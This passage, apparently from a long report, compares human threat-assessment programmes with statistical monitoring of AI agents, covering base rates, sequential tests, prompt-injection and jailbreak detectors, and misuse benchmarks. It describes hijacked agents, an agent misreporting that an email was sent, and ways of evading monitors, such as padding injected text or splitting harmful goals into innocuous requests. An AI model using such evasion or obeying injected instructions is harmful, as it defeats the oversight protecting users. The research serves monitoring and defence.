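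Critics object most strongly to who gets assessed. The Appeal, citing a Searchlight New Mexico investigation, reported that in Albuquerque in 2018–19, children in special education made up 18% of students but 56% of those assessed. One was a first-grader with autism whom his school deemed a "high-level threat". New America's *Threat Assessment Systems as a School Safety Strategy* cites research in which schools referred Black students at about 1.3 times the rate of White students. The National Disability Rights Network's *The Problems with Threat Assessments in Schools* argues that some teams have become "judge, jury, and executioner", deciding guilt and punishment when their job is to assess danger.

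Cornell's group has replied mainly with evidence about what happens after a referral. In *Behavioral threat assessment and equity in exclusionary school discipline*, Cornell, Maeng and colleagues (2025) analysed about 19,000 assessed students in Florida. Black and Hispanic students had slightly higher suspension rates than White students but similar rates of expulsion and transfer, and disabled students had lower rates of exclusion than others. In Maeng's earlier analysis, the odds of expulsion were 1.4 times as high for Black students as for White students, although schools expelled fewer than 2% of either group. In the randomised trial, the benefits did not differ significantly between Black and White students, but the trial included only 48 White students and could easily have missed a difference.

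This doesn't answer the complaint about referrals, because a school can treat every assessed student alike and still assess disabled students too readily. Cornell, Kerere and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the disproportion in *Referral rates for school threat assessment*, reporting that 41% of 15,301 Florida assessments concerned students with disabilities.

In Kerere and colleagues' data, students with individual special education plans were slightly more likely than other assessed students to attack afterwards. If schools referred disabled students on weaker grounds, one would expect fewer of them to attack, so this is some indirect evidence against the criticism. It isn't conclusive, because the schools themselves recorded the attacks and might record a disabled child's outburst more readily. An outburst caused by a disability may also have nothing to do with a plan to hurt anyone.

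### Universities and public figures

Universities have to consider outsiders, such as a former partner who follows an employee to work, as well as their own students. For *A Multifactorial Model of Threat Assessment Activity Applied to Educational Settings* (2018), Maria Rosa Viñas-Racionero studied 332 cases reported to a Midwestern university's police department between 2006 and 2016. The people reported often contacted several targets repeatedly, usually over a personal matter. Unresolved conflicts and severe mental disorder increased the risk that someone would physically approach a target.

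Most cases required measures to restrict the person's behaviour and prevent further face-to-face contact. Viñas-Racionero used a structural equation model, which estimates many relationships together, to test how the risk factors, interventions and later behaviour were related. Problematic behaviour declined over time and, based on the model, the interventions appeared to have helped.

This study bears more directly than the school trial on whether intervention stops someone from moving towards a target, but it had no comparable group of people whom the police left alone. Victims tend to call the police when harassment is at its worst, so some of it would probably have subsided anyway (regression to the mean).

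Threat assessment became the standard approach at American universities after the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech. In December 2026 researchers at RAND, a research organisation, and the US Secret Service published *Behavioral Threat Assessment and Management at Institutions of Higher Education*. They studied how universities organise and run their threat assessment programmes, what difficulties they face and where they need more support, so the study does not settle whether campuses with a programme suffer fewer attacks.

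The best-documented programme for protecting public figures is Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, which police and mental health services have run together since 2006. It deals with people fixated on a politician, a member of the royal family or a cause, and receives about 1,000 referrals a year. After initial enquiries, staff assess around half of the referrals as low risk and investigate the rest. Police officers, nurses and psychiatrists work in the same unit, so they can combine a record of someone's letters and visits with knowledge of that person's illness.

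David James and colleagues at the centre published the outcomes of its first 100 cases in 2010. Of these people, 86% had a psychotic illness. Hospitals admitted 57%, and another 26% received treatment in the community. The centre reported that its intervention had reduced the risk to low in 80% of cases.

The last figure is the least reliable, because the centre assessed its own results and had no untreated group for comparison. A fall in assessed risk also doesn't show that an attack was prevented. The figures on illness and treatment are more useful, because many of these people needed psychiatric care whether or not they would ever have hurt a politician. The centre could therefore help someone even when the suspicion of violence was mistaken. The help wasn't always voluntary, though. By June 2009, local health services had detained 246 people under mental health law after the centre referred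 them. If a person would never have attacked anyone, only their illness could justify detaining them.

### Looking for nervous passengers

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, ran a programme that sounds similar. Its officers watched people in airport queues for signs of stress, fear or deception, and gave points for each sign. A passenger with enough points had to answer questions and undergo a further search. If that raised more concern, the officers called the police. The agency deployed the programme widely in 2007 and had spent about $900 million on it by 2013.

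That year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *TSA Should Limit Future Funding for Behavior Detection Activities*. The office looked at reviews of more than 400 studies on how well people detect deception from behaviour, which found that they did no better than chance or only slightly better. In one review, people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

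The auditors also examined records from 49 airports for 2011 and 2012. Officers had picked out about 61,000 passengers for further screening and referred about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365. That is about one arrest for every 170 passengers picked out, and an arrest does not mean that the person threatened the flight, since smugglers and people with outstanding warrants also have reason to be nervous at an airport. Individual officers picked out between 0 and 26 passengers per 160 hours of work, which suggests that they were not applying the same standard.

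A 2011 Department of Homeland Security study provided some evidence for the programme, finding that officers identified high-risk passengers more often than random selection did. The auditors considered the study's methods too flawed to show that the programme worked. The study also relied on outcomes such as carrying false documents, because its sample contained no terrorists.

The agency later reduced its list of signs to 36. In a second review in 2017, the Government Accountability Office found no valid evidence for 28 of them. Of the 178 sources the agency had cited in support of the list, 137 were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites, and only three provided valid evidence for any of the signs. The agency had no good reason to rely on the 28 signs, although the review did not show that they are useless.

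Officers in the airport programme could learn much less about people than a threat assessment team can. They saw strangers for a few minutes at most and had no record of their past behaviour. They couldn't ask a passenger's colleagues whether the passenger was always this anxious. The signs they looked for, such as sweating, aren't directly related to an attack and have many innocent causes, including a fear of flying or a late taxi. By contrast, a school team can find out whether a student who made a threat has a gun, has chosen a victim or has set a date, all of which bear directly on an attack.

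The programme's failure therefore counts mainly against judging intentions from a brief view of someone's manner, even if an agency calls this "behaviour detection", and only weakly against following what people do over time. An AI monitor that scores one tool call without knowing the user's task would have a similar problem, although it would be judging an action rather than someone's manner.

### Handling false alarms

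Schools and the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre flag many people who would never have attacked anyone. They can tolerate this because they do very little at first. A school administrator who hears about a threat may only need to talk to the student and a witness. If the case looks more serious, the team brings in psychologists and the police. Most false alarms therefore end before anyone does anything drastic. In Florida, about four in five assessments ended with a finding of a transient threat or no threat.

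Each further step also brings in information that the first report lacked. Teachers may know that two students have been fighting for weeks, and a parent may know whether there is a gun at home. This helps only if the sources are independent, since three teachers who have all heard the same rumour provide little more evidence than one.

The response can then match the level of concern. In Florida, 73% of assessed students received some kind of service, and schools referred a third for mental health care, according to Maeng. Schools increased their monitoring of 20%. Police charged 1.8% and arrested 0.7%. If a student was never going to hurt anyone, a meeting with a counsellor wastes an hour or may even help, but an arrest could do lasting harm. A programme can therefore offer counselling on weak evidence, but it needs much stronger evidence to call the police.

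Schools often fail to follow this approach in practice. Florida schools gave out-of-school suspensions to 26% of assessed students, although teams considered only 18% of the cases substantive, so at least some students were suspended for threats that their school did not consider serious. Cornell told Chalkbeat (2025) that alarmed parents and teachers can pressure schools to expel a student even after a team has found no serious threat. The Hechinger Report described a special education student who, after being flagged, spent eight months out of school with limited online teaching while his mother disputed the district's decision.

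### Why prevention is hard to prove

Suppose a team learns that a student has bought a gun and written down the names of classmates. The police take the gun, a psychologist sees the student every week, and no attack happens. The team may have prevented one, or the student might have lost interest anyway. Nobody can observe what the student would have done without the intervention.

Researchers usually deal with this by comparing groups, but attacks are so rare that the groups have to be very large. In the randomised trial, 3.5% of students carried out their threats. If training halved that rate, a new trial would need about 1,300 threatening students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2012 trial had about 100. For serious injuries, at Florida's rate of 0.23%, each group would need about 20,000 students, which means nearly two years of cases from almost the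 whole state. Even these numbers are too low, because a trial would assign whole schools and students at the same school tend to resemble each other. A trial to measure the effect on school shootings is not feasible, because they are even rarer.

Comparing a state before and after it adopts threat assessment covers far more students, but other things change at the same time. Florida introduced threat assessment teams along with several other security measures after the 2018 shooting, so a later fall in violence could have come from any of them.

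Counting the attacks that schools say they stopped does not solve the problem either, because early interventions that work are the least likely to be counted. Florida schools reported that 6.4% of threats were attempted and averted. That figure includes a student whom a teacher restrained during a fight, but not one who gave up a plan after a month of counselling, before attempting anything.

Reviewers who judge whether a past attack could have been prevented also have to imagine what would have happened if staff had acted differently. They work with the same hindsight and incomplete records as researchers who study past attackers. *Brown releases Safety and Security Action Plan to further strengthen preparedness* (2026), for example, reports that consultants hired by Brown University concluded it was "highly unlikely" that anyone could have prevented the shooting on its campus in December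 2025.

Frequent behaviours, such as repeated letters or attempts to get near a target, are easier to measure than attacks. Viñas-Racionero's study measured such behaviours, but a trial that randomly assigned comparable low-risk cases to different kinds of follow-up could do so better. It could show whether an intervention keeps people away from their targets, though approaching a target is an imperfect proxy for attacking one.

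## How rarity affects false alarms, and when a sequence of signs helps

Because attacks are rare, prevention is hard to prove and alarms are hard to trust. A monitor that follows an agent over hundreds of steps has many more chances to raise a false alarm than a filter that checks one input. It also collects more evidence, so whether longer monitoring helps depends on how the monitor combines that evidence.

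### Calculating precision

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The monitor flags 90 of the 100 harmful sessions and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are true, so the precision is 1.8%, and an investigator has to open about 56 flagged sessions to find one harmful one.

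The general formula is a form of Bayes' rule:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

If 2% of the sessions are harmful instead, the same monitor raises 1,800 true alarms and 4,900 false ones, so its precision is 27%. If a developer tests it on a set of sessions where half are harmful, its precision is 95%. The monitor is the same in all three cases, so a precision figure means little without the base rate.

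When harm is rare, reducing false positives improves precision far more than catching the last few harmful sessions. If 1 in 1,000 sessions is harmful and the false positive rate is 5%, raising recall from 90% to 100% only raises precision from 1.8% to 2.0%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% while recall stays at 90% raises precision to 47%.

This calculation is often easier with odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a session is harmful are 1 to 999. An alarm is 18 times more likely in a harmful session than in a harmless one (90% divided by 5%), so it multiplies the odds by 18, giving 18 to 999. Statisticians call this multiplier the likelihood ratio. An alarm with a ratio of 18 is strong evidence, but the session is still probably harmless because harmful sessions are so rare.

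### People and computer networks

Attacks by people are far rarer than 1 in 1,000. The FBI's study of active shooters started from 160 shootings between 2000 and 2013, or about 11 a year, in a country with roughly 250 million adults. If a programme screened every adult each year with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, it would flag about 12.5 million people to find ten shooters.

The study's best sign does little to change this. Recent suicidal thinking was about eight times as common among the shooters as among all adults (a likelihood ratio of about 8), but of the ten million adults who have such thoughts in a year, only about four would become active shooters. Threat assessment avoids the worst of this problem by assessing people someone has reported, because the base rate among them is much higher than in the population.

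Computer security had the same difficulty long before AI agents. Intrusion detection systems look for break-ins in a computer network's activity records. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined an office with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. He then grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten, of which only 2 were intrusions.

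Even if the system catches every intrusion, it needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 events for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day alongside the two real ones. At that rate, Axelsson wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He cited research in places such as power stations and steel mills suggesting that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

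Several of the systems Axelsson found published results for had false positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than he required. A few came close to his requirement, mostly when they looked for known attacks. His traffic figures were assumptions, but anyone can repeat the calculation with their own.

The base rate also depends on what is being counted. In Axelsson's office, 1 in 50,000 events is part of an intrusion, but if each intrusion involves a different user's account, about 1 in 12 accounts is affected each day. Now suppose that 1 in 1,000 agent sessions is harmful, each session has 100 steps, and five steps in a harmful session do the damage. Then only 1 step in 20,000 is harmful. A monitor that judges whole sessions therefore has a higher base rate than one that judges each step separately, but each session gives it 100 opportunities to make a mistake.

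### More steps give more chances for error

Suppose a monitor checks every step, flags the session if any step looks wrong, and has a false positive rate of 0.1% per step. If its errors are independent, a harmless session of 500 steps has a 61% chance (0.999^500) of getting through without a flag, so the monitor flags 39% of such sessions. It would flag only 4% of harmless sessions as short as the forty-step billing job, but 86% of those with 2,000 steps. To flag no more than 5% of harmless 500-step sessions, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% per step.

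Real errors probably aren't independent. A monitor that wrongly flags a company's backup script will flag it every time the script runs, so its false flags will be concentrated in a few sessions. With an average of half a false flag per 500-step session, the share of sessions flagged could be anywhere from 0.1%, if every step in the flagged sessions is a false flag, to 50%, if no session has more than one. The 39% figure is near the high end of that range.

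False-alarm rates per step and per session are easy to confuse. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which covers how to detect when a language model starts making things up, uses the rate per step, so a rate of 0.1% means one false alarm every 1,000 steps on average. A rate of 0.1% per session would be a far stricter standard, with only one harmless session in 1,000 ever triggering an alarm.

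### More steps also give more evidence

Suppose a monitor looks for three signs, each ten times as likely in harmful sessions as in harmless ones. If the signs are independent, each one multiplies the odds of harm by ten. Starting from 1 to 999, the odds become 10 to 999 after the first sign, 100 to 999 after the second and 1,000 to 999 after the third. The chance of harm is therefore about 1% after one sign and about 50% after all three.

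If the three signs always occur together, the second and third add nothing, and the odds stay at 10 to 999. For example, an agent making a backup and an agent stealing passwords may both open a configuration file, copy it and compress the copy. Once the monitor has seen the agent open and copy the file, the compression hardly helps to tell the two apart. A web request to an unfamiliar address might help a lot, because most backups go to an address that the company already uses.

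For each new sign, the monitor therefore has to estimate how much likelier it is in a harmful session than in a harmless one, given everything that has already happened. If, once the first sign has appeared, the second and third are each only twice as likely in a harmful session as in a harmless one, the odds of harm end at 40 to 999, or about 4%. Likewise, if a divorce explains someone's poor sleep, drinking and isolation, an assessor who treats them as three separate warnings counts the divorce three times.

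Ordinary steps are evidence that a session is harmless. Three suspicious steps among ten are stronger evidence of harm than three among 500, since a long harmless session will often contain a few. A monitor that only adds up suspicious steps will flag almost any session that runs long enough.

### Wald's test

Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) describes a way to weigh both kinds of evidence. Wald developed it for factories, where an inspector wants to test as few items as possible before accepting or rejecting a batch.

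To apply the test to agents, one first estimates how often suspicious steps occur in harmful and harmless sessions. If they make up 20% of the steps in harmful sessions and 2% in harmless ones, a suspicious step has a likelihood ratio of 10. An ordinary step has a ratio of 0.82 (80% divided by 98%), so it counts slightly in the agent's favour. The test starts at 1 and multiplies by the ratio for each step. If the product reaches an upper limit, the test raises an alarm. If it falls to a lower limit, the test clears the session. Otherwise the test continues to the next step.

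The upper limit controls false alarms. Across harmless sessions of any length, the product averages 1. At most 1 in 1,000 of these sessions can ever reach an upper limit of 1,000, because otherwise the average would be above 1. The false positive rate for a whole session is therefore at most 0.1%, whether the session has 40 steps or 500. This guarantee depends on the ratios being correct and accounting for any dependence between steps.

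Wald's test assumes that a session is either harmful or harmless from the start. This assumption fits prompt injection poorly, since an agent may work normally for an hour before it reads the planted paragraph. With a lower limit of 0.1, the test clears the session after twelve ordinary steps and stops. Without a lower limit, the test continues, but later signs first have to cancel out a long run of ordinary steps.

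### The CUSUM rule

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) rule, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, deals with changes that happen partway through. It uses logarithms, so the monitor adds instead of multiplying. With the rates above and logarithms to base 10, each suspicious step adds 1 and each ordinary step subtracts about 0.09. If the total would fall below zero, the rule resets it to zero, so an agent cannot build up credit from earlier ordinary steps.

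The table shows a session in which an agent reads a prompt injection after 20 ordinary steps. The limit is 3, which corresponds to a product of 1,000.

| Step | Action | Score | Total without resets | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Ordinary work | −0.09 each | −1.80 | 0 |
| 21 | Opens a password file | +1 | −0.80 | 1.00 |
| 22 | Runs a test | −0.09 | −0.89 | 0.91 |
| 23 | Copies the passwords | +1 | 0.11 | 1.91 |
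| 24 | Compresses the copy | +1 | 1.11 | 2.91 |
| 25 | Requests an unfamiliar address | +1 | 2.11 | 3.91 (alarm) |

The CUSUM total passes the limit at step 25, while the total without resets is still below it. The alarm comes at the web request, so it prevents the theft only if the monitor reads the call before the tool carries it out. The scores also treat copying and compressing as independent signs, which probably makes the monitor seem faster than it is.

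A limit of 2 would have raised the alarm one step earlier, but it would also produce more false alarms. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a model has reasoned for long enough, shows how the limit affects the average number of steps before a false alarm. In base 10, that average is at least 100 steps for a limit of 2, at least 1,000 for a limit of 3, and at least 10,000 for a limit of 4. A limit of 3 could therefore still flag up to about 39% of harmless 500-step sessions, and a limit of 4 up to about 5%. CUSUM is more prone to false alarms than Wald's test at the same limit because every reset creates another opportunity for one.

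Raising the limit by 1 makes the guarantee against false alarms ten times stronger and, at the rates assumed here, delays the alarm by only about eight steps on average. This is the best argument for accumulating evidence. Waiting for more evidence doesn't help, though, if the agent can do the damage in three steps.

### Trying these rules on agents

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) adapts Wald's idea to agents that fail at their tasks. A verifier model scores the agent's work after each step. E-valuator uses a few hundred finished sessions to learn a ratio: how much more likely the whole series of scores so far is in a failing session than in a successful one. Because it considers the scores together, it doesn't need to assume that the steps are independent. It then uses the highest ratio reached in each successful session to set a limit that only a chosen share of successful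 sessions should ever exceed.

In one test, on the HotpotQA question set, the researchers allowed false alarms in up to 40% of successful sessions. Comparing each of the verifier's scores with a fixed cut-off flagged 60% of successful sessions and caught 84% of failing ones. E-valuator flagged only 31% of successful sessions and still caught 78% of failing ones.

A monitor with a 31% false positive rate would be useless for detecting rare harm. By the researchers' formula, it takes about 3,000 successful sessions to set a limit that keeps the rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. A company with many users could collect those quickly, but it would have more trouble finding enough harmful sessions to learn what harm looks like.

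In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) trained a monitor only on healthy sessions, so it needed no bad examples. The monitor predicts measurements of the agent's next step, such as the content of its output and which tool it calls, and CUSUM adds up the prediction errors. Dubey compared it with a simpler detector that has no memory and measures how unusual each step is. The failures were faults such as endless loops, chains of tool errors and drifting away from the goal, not deliberate misconduct.

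The advantage of a detector with memory depended on how long the agent continued after going wrong. In 1,002 sessions with deliberately inserted failures, CUSUM caught 9 percentage points more of the failures than the simpler detector when at most three steps remained after the failure, 14 points more with four to eight steps, and 40 points more with nine or more. In a separate collection of agent failures, 61% of the failing sessions ended within three steps of the first error, and neither detector caught any of them.

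The monitor also needed recalibrating for each model. When Dubey calibrated it on one small model and used it on another, it flagged 75% of healthy sessions and ranked failures barely better than chance. Recalibrated on the second model, it had an AUC of 0.885. A company that changes its agent's model may therefore have to reset its alarm limits.

### How precise detectors are when harm is rare

Most published tests of agent detectors don't show how the detectors would perform if attacks were rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. They then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial sessions, including some in which a prompt injection takes over the agent.

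One of these detectors uses counts of how often the agent called each tool, along with ten general features such as the number of steps, the share of calls that write or send something, and the length of the tool results. It doesn't read any text. When the session has finished, it combines these into one weighted score using logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

This detector had a high AUC (0.879), but most of its alarms would be false if attacks were rare. At a threshold chosen to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, it caught 77% of those in the test data and flagged 19% of the harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision is 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it compares harmful and harmless sessions one to one, while at a 2% base rate there are 49 harmless sessions for every harmful one.

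Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The detector flagged 12% of the ordinary ones but 39% of the "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell apart from attacks. At the same 2% base rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. A company whose agents often handle passwords or make payments for legitimate reasons can expect precision closer to 3.9%.

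Another detector, a small neural network, read the tool calls in order. At the same base rate, it had a precision of 24% and a lower recall, 68%. This suggests that the order of an agent's actions contains information that the counts miss, although the two detectors also differ in other ways. The network's advantage depended on familiar tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools, its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%, and it ranked sessions less well than the detector that only counts. Training the network with some of the names hidden kept its false positive rate below about 7%.

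Attackers might also be able to evade both detectors, which rely heavily on the length of tool results. Adding 1,200 characters to the text containing the injection cut the counting detector's recall from 77% to 3% and the network's to zero. The researchers tested only the effect on the scores, so they don't know whether agents would still follow the longer injections.

They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. At each step, it gives a language model the original request and the record of what the agent has done, and asks whether the agent is now working towards something the user never asked for. It flags the whole session if it flags any step, so every extra step is another chance for a false alarm. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions in AgentDojo, a collection of recorded agent runs, but 31% of those in AgentDrift. A monitor that raises few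 false alarms on one set of sessions may therefore raise too many to be usable on another.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026) had similar results with a different problem in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. They looked for silent failures, in which a customer service agent leaves a task unfinished but reports no error and writes a fluent reply. Their detector reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. It learns the normal range of these numbers from successful sessions and scores each new session by its most unusual step. It then adds a score for tool errors and another for how far the agent's text differs from that of successful sessions.

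With the threshold set to flag 10% of successful sessions, the detector caught 63% of the failures. In the test data, 98% of the flagged sessions were failures, but only because 87% of all the test sessions were failures. If 5% of sessions failed, 25% of the flagged sessions would be failures, and if 1% failed, 6% would be.

Naagarajan and Streif also compared using only the most unusual step with averaging the three most unusual steps. Averaging did significantly better on three of their datasets. It tended to help with arithmetic tasks, where a wrong answer disturbed several steps slightly. Using the single most unusual step worked better with agents that gave up, because the failure was concentrated in one place. Combining steps therefore helps when the evidence is spread across several of them, but can dilute evidence that is concentrated in one.

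The next table applies Bayes' rule to the rates measured in these two papers, including a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Detector and test data | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts, AgentDrift | 77% | 19% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Tool order, AgentDrift | 68% | 4.5% | 24% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3, AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 9.6% | 0.5% |
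| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88% | 3.8% | 32% | 2.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Silent failures, customer service | 63% | 10% | 11% | 0.6% |

### Checking flagged sessions again

A detector with a precision of 2% can still be useful if its alarms only decide which sessions get a closer look. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using theirs to rank sessions for human review. In the example of 100,000 sessions, the first monitor flagged 90 harmful and 4,995 harmless ones. A second check of those sessions, with the same recall and false positive rate but independent errors, would leave 81 harmful and about 250 harmless sessions, a precision of 24%. A third such check would leave 73 harmful and about 12 harmless sessions, a precision of 85%, but the three checks together would miss 27 of the 100 harmful sessions.

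Graded responses in schools rely on this arithmetic, since each further step brings in a parent or teacher who knows something new. A second language model reading the same record is less likely to provide independent evidence. When the Llama and Claude versions of AlignmentCheck decided which sessions to flag, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that agreement comes from both being right, so the figure doesn't show how often they make the same mistakes. A check that uses different evidence, such as asking the user whether they wanted the agent to copy the passwords, is more likely to catch the first monitor's errors.

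## Experiments comparing input screening with monitoring of actions

Input screening and action monitoring rely on different evidence, so each could catch problems the other misses. Researchers have mostly tested them separately, on different problems, so the results are hard to compare.

### What input screening does well

Besides acting early, input screening takes much less computation than rereading a long session, because it checks one message at a time. The best-documented example protects a chatbot from jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get a model to answer a question it would normally refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the filters that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built for this purpose. Anthropic wrote a list of allowed subjects, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden ones, such as recipes for mustard gas, and used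 Claude to generate example conversations from the list. It then trained one classifier to check the user's message and another to check the reply.

The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The system needed 23.7% more computing. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week in February 2025. Four participants got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question.

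The two classifiers worked separately, which was a weakness because a reply written in code words can look harmless without the message that explains the code. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the reply as the model writes it, together with the message it answers. This took a lot of compute, so they added a first stage that uses less. In the final version, that stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system refuses a request only if their combined score is high enough.

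In the table, a serious breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Computing cost compared with the first system | Serious breaches per million attack queries | Ordinary requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
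| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version of its classifier system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers achieved one serious breach and found no universal jailbreak.

The savings are better established than the gain in security, because there were few breaches. Attackers breached the separate classifiers 13 times in 695,000 queries and the exchange classifier twice in 226,000. If the two systems were equally secure, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

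The low rate of false alarms is more convincing. The final version flagged 0.05% of real requests over a month, and some of those flags may have been correct, so its false positive rate was at most about 0.05%. None of the agent monitors in the previous section had a rate nearly as low. But the classifiers' task is easier, since they only need to detect a narrow range of subjects (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), and the harm is in the text of the reply rather than in a series of ordinary-looking commands.

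### Harm from harmless requests

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which computer-use agents, which operate a computer much as a person would, did damage even though the request and everything the agents read were harmless. In one case, a user wanted to set up an account with restricted access through SSH, a common way to log in to a machine remotely. The agent changed the settings for the whole machine instead of only for that account, which allowed password logins for everyone and made the machine easier to break into.

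The researchers started from everyday tasks in OSWorld, a standard test for such agents. A language model suggested something that could plausibly go wrong and slightly reworded the request to make that more likely, while keeping the request realistic and harmless. An agent then attempted the task, and the language model revised the wording based on what the agent did.

This search got Claude 4.5 Haiku to do something harmful in up to 72.5% of the cases involving the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications. These are success rates for a determined search, so they can't be used to estimate the rate at which ordinary requests end badly, which is probably far lower.

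The rewordings relied on common features of requests, such as omitting a safety condition or giving the agent broad discretion. A different kind of input check, which asks users to clarify vague requests, might therefore help. But most requests leave something out, so querying every incomplete one would soon become a nuisance.

If the input gives no warning, a monitor has to examine the agent's actions to recognise the harm. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 596 trajectories that contain no attack, averaging 24 steps. In the 430 risky ones, the agent makes a mistake with potentially serious consequences, such as transferring money without confirming the recipient or reporting that an email was sent when it wasn't.

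The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified 85% of the artificial trajectories correctly, compared with 93% for trained people. Calling every trajectory risky would have scored 75%, only 10 percentage points below the model.

Finding the step where the agent went wrong was harder. The researchers measured this with F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. When an answer could be off by up to three steps in either direction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 59 out of 100 and people scored 90. When they also had to choose the type of mistake from a list of twelve, the scores fell to 36 and 73. A company can pause a session on a general suspicion, but repairing the damage requires finding the faulty step.

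Guard models, which developers train specifically to label text or conduct as safe or unsafe, did worse. Of the six that Wang and colleagues tested, two labeled almost every trajectory safe, probably because they screen for forbidden subjects and a mistaken bank transfer doesn't involve one. Two others labeled almost every trajectory unsafe.

Three people reviewed each artificial trajectory, and the researchers kept only those that all three accepted. This will have removed many ambiguous cases, so real sessions may be harder to judge.

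### Comparing actions with the user's goal

Some tools already combine the two approaches. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a check that sounds like an input filter but also evaluates the agent's next action. Before the agent uses a tool, a language model compares the call with the user's request. If the user asked about the weather in Tokyo and the agent tries to wire $1,000 to an unknown recipient, the check blocks the transfer. It doesn't need to find the planted text that caused the transfer, and it would also work if the agent had made a mistake.

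The check examines what tools return as well. For example, it flags a weather report that comes with the user's bank balance.

OpenAI tested the detector on 1,000 artificial conversations, half of which contained misbehaviour. The default version caught 98.6% of the bad conversations while flagging 1% of the good ones. Even so, if only 1 in 1,000 conversations were bad, it would raise about ten false alarms for every bad conversation it caught.

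The test cases also seem easy. In one, an agent asked to schedule a meeting looks up the user's bank accounts. The billing example would be harder, because opening a configuration file could well be part of fixing the test. Each check takes about 1.5 seconds, so checking both the call and its result for all forty tool calls in that job would add about two minutes.

### Requests that are harmful only together

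Comparing actions with the user's goal is less useful when the user is the attacker. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. The agent carries out each request, so its actions match the user's instructions.

In 2025 Yueh-Han Chen, Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed a monitor for decomposition attacks in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), the monitor rereads all the user's requests each time a new one arrives, estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal, and stops the session if that probability passes a limit. Chen and colleagues tried ten models as monitors. Small models given worked examples, or instructions to reason step by step, did better than more expensive reasoning models.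 Mixing harmless requests in with the harmful ones made the attacks harder to recognise.

This monitor is applied to the sequence of inputs, meaning the user's requests, and not to the agent's actions. Chen and colleagues also counted an alarm as successful if it came up to the request that made the harmful goal achievable. An alarm at the first request got full credit, so the score didn't distinguish a well-founded alarm from a lucky early guess.

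### One benchmark for both kinds of attack

Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on both decomposition attacks and prompt injections, and measured when each monitor raised its first alarm. Their benchmark contains about 6,200 artificial trajectories. The decomposition trajectories include 582 harmful ones, 583 harmless ones and another 582 in which harmless requests interrupt the harmful ones. A further 1,644 copy the start of a harmful trajectory but end with the agent refusing to continue. The remaining 2,828 involve prompt injections, and the agent obeys the planted instruction in 1,881 and ignores it in 947.

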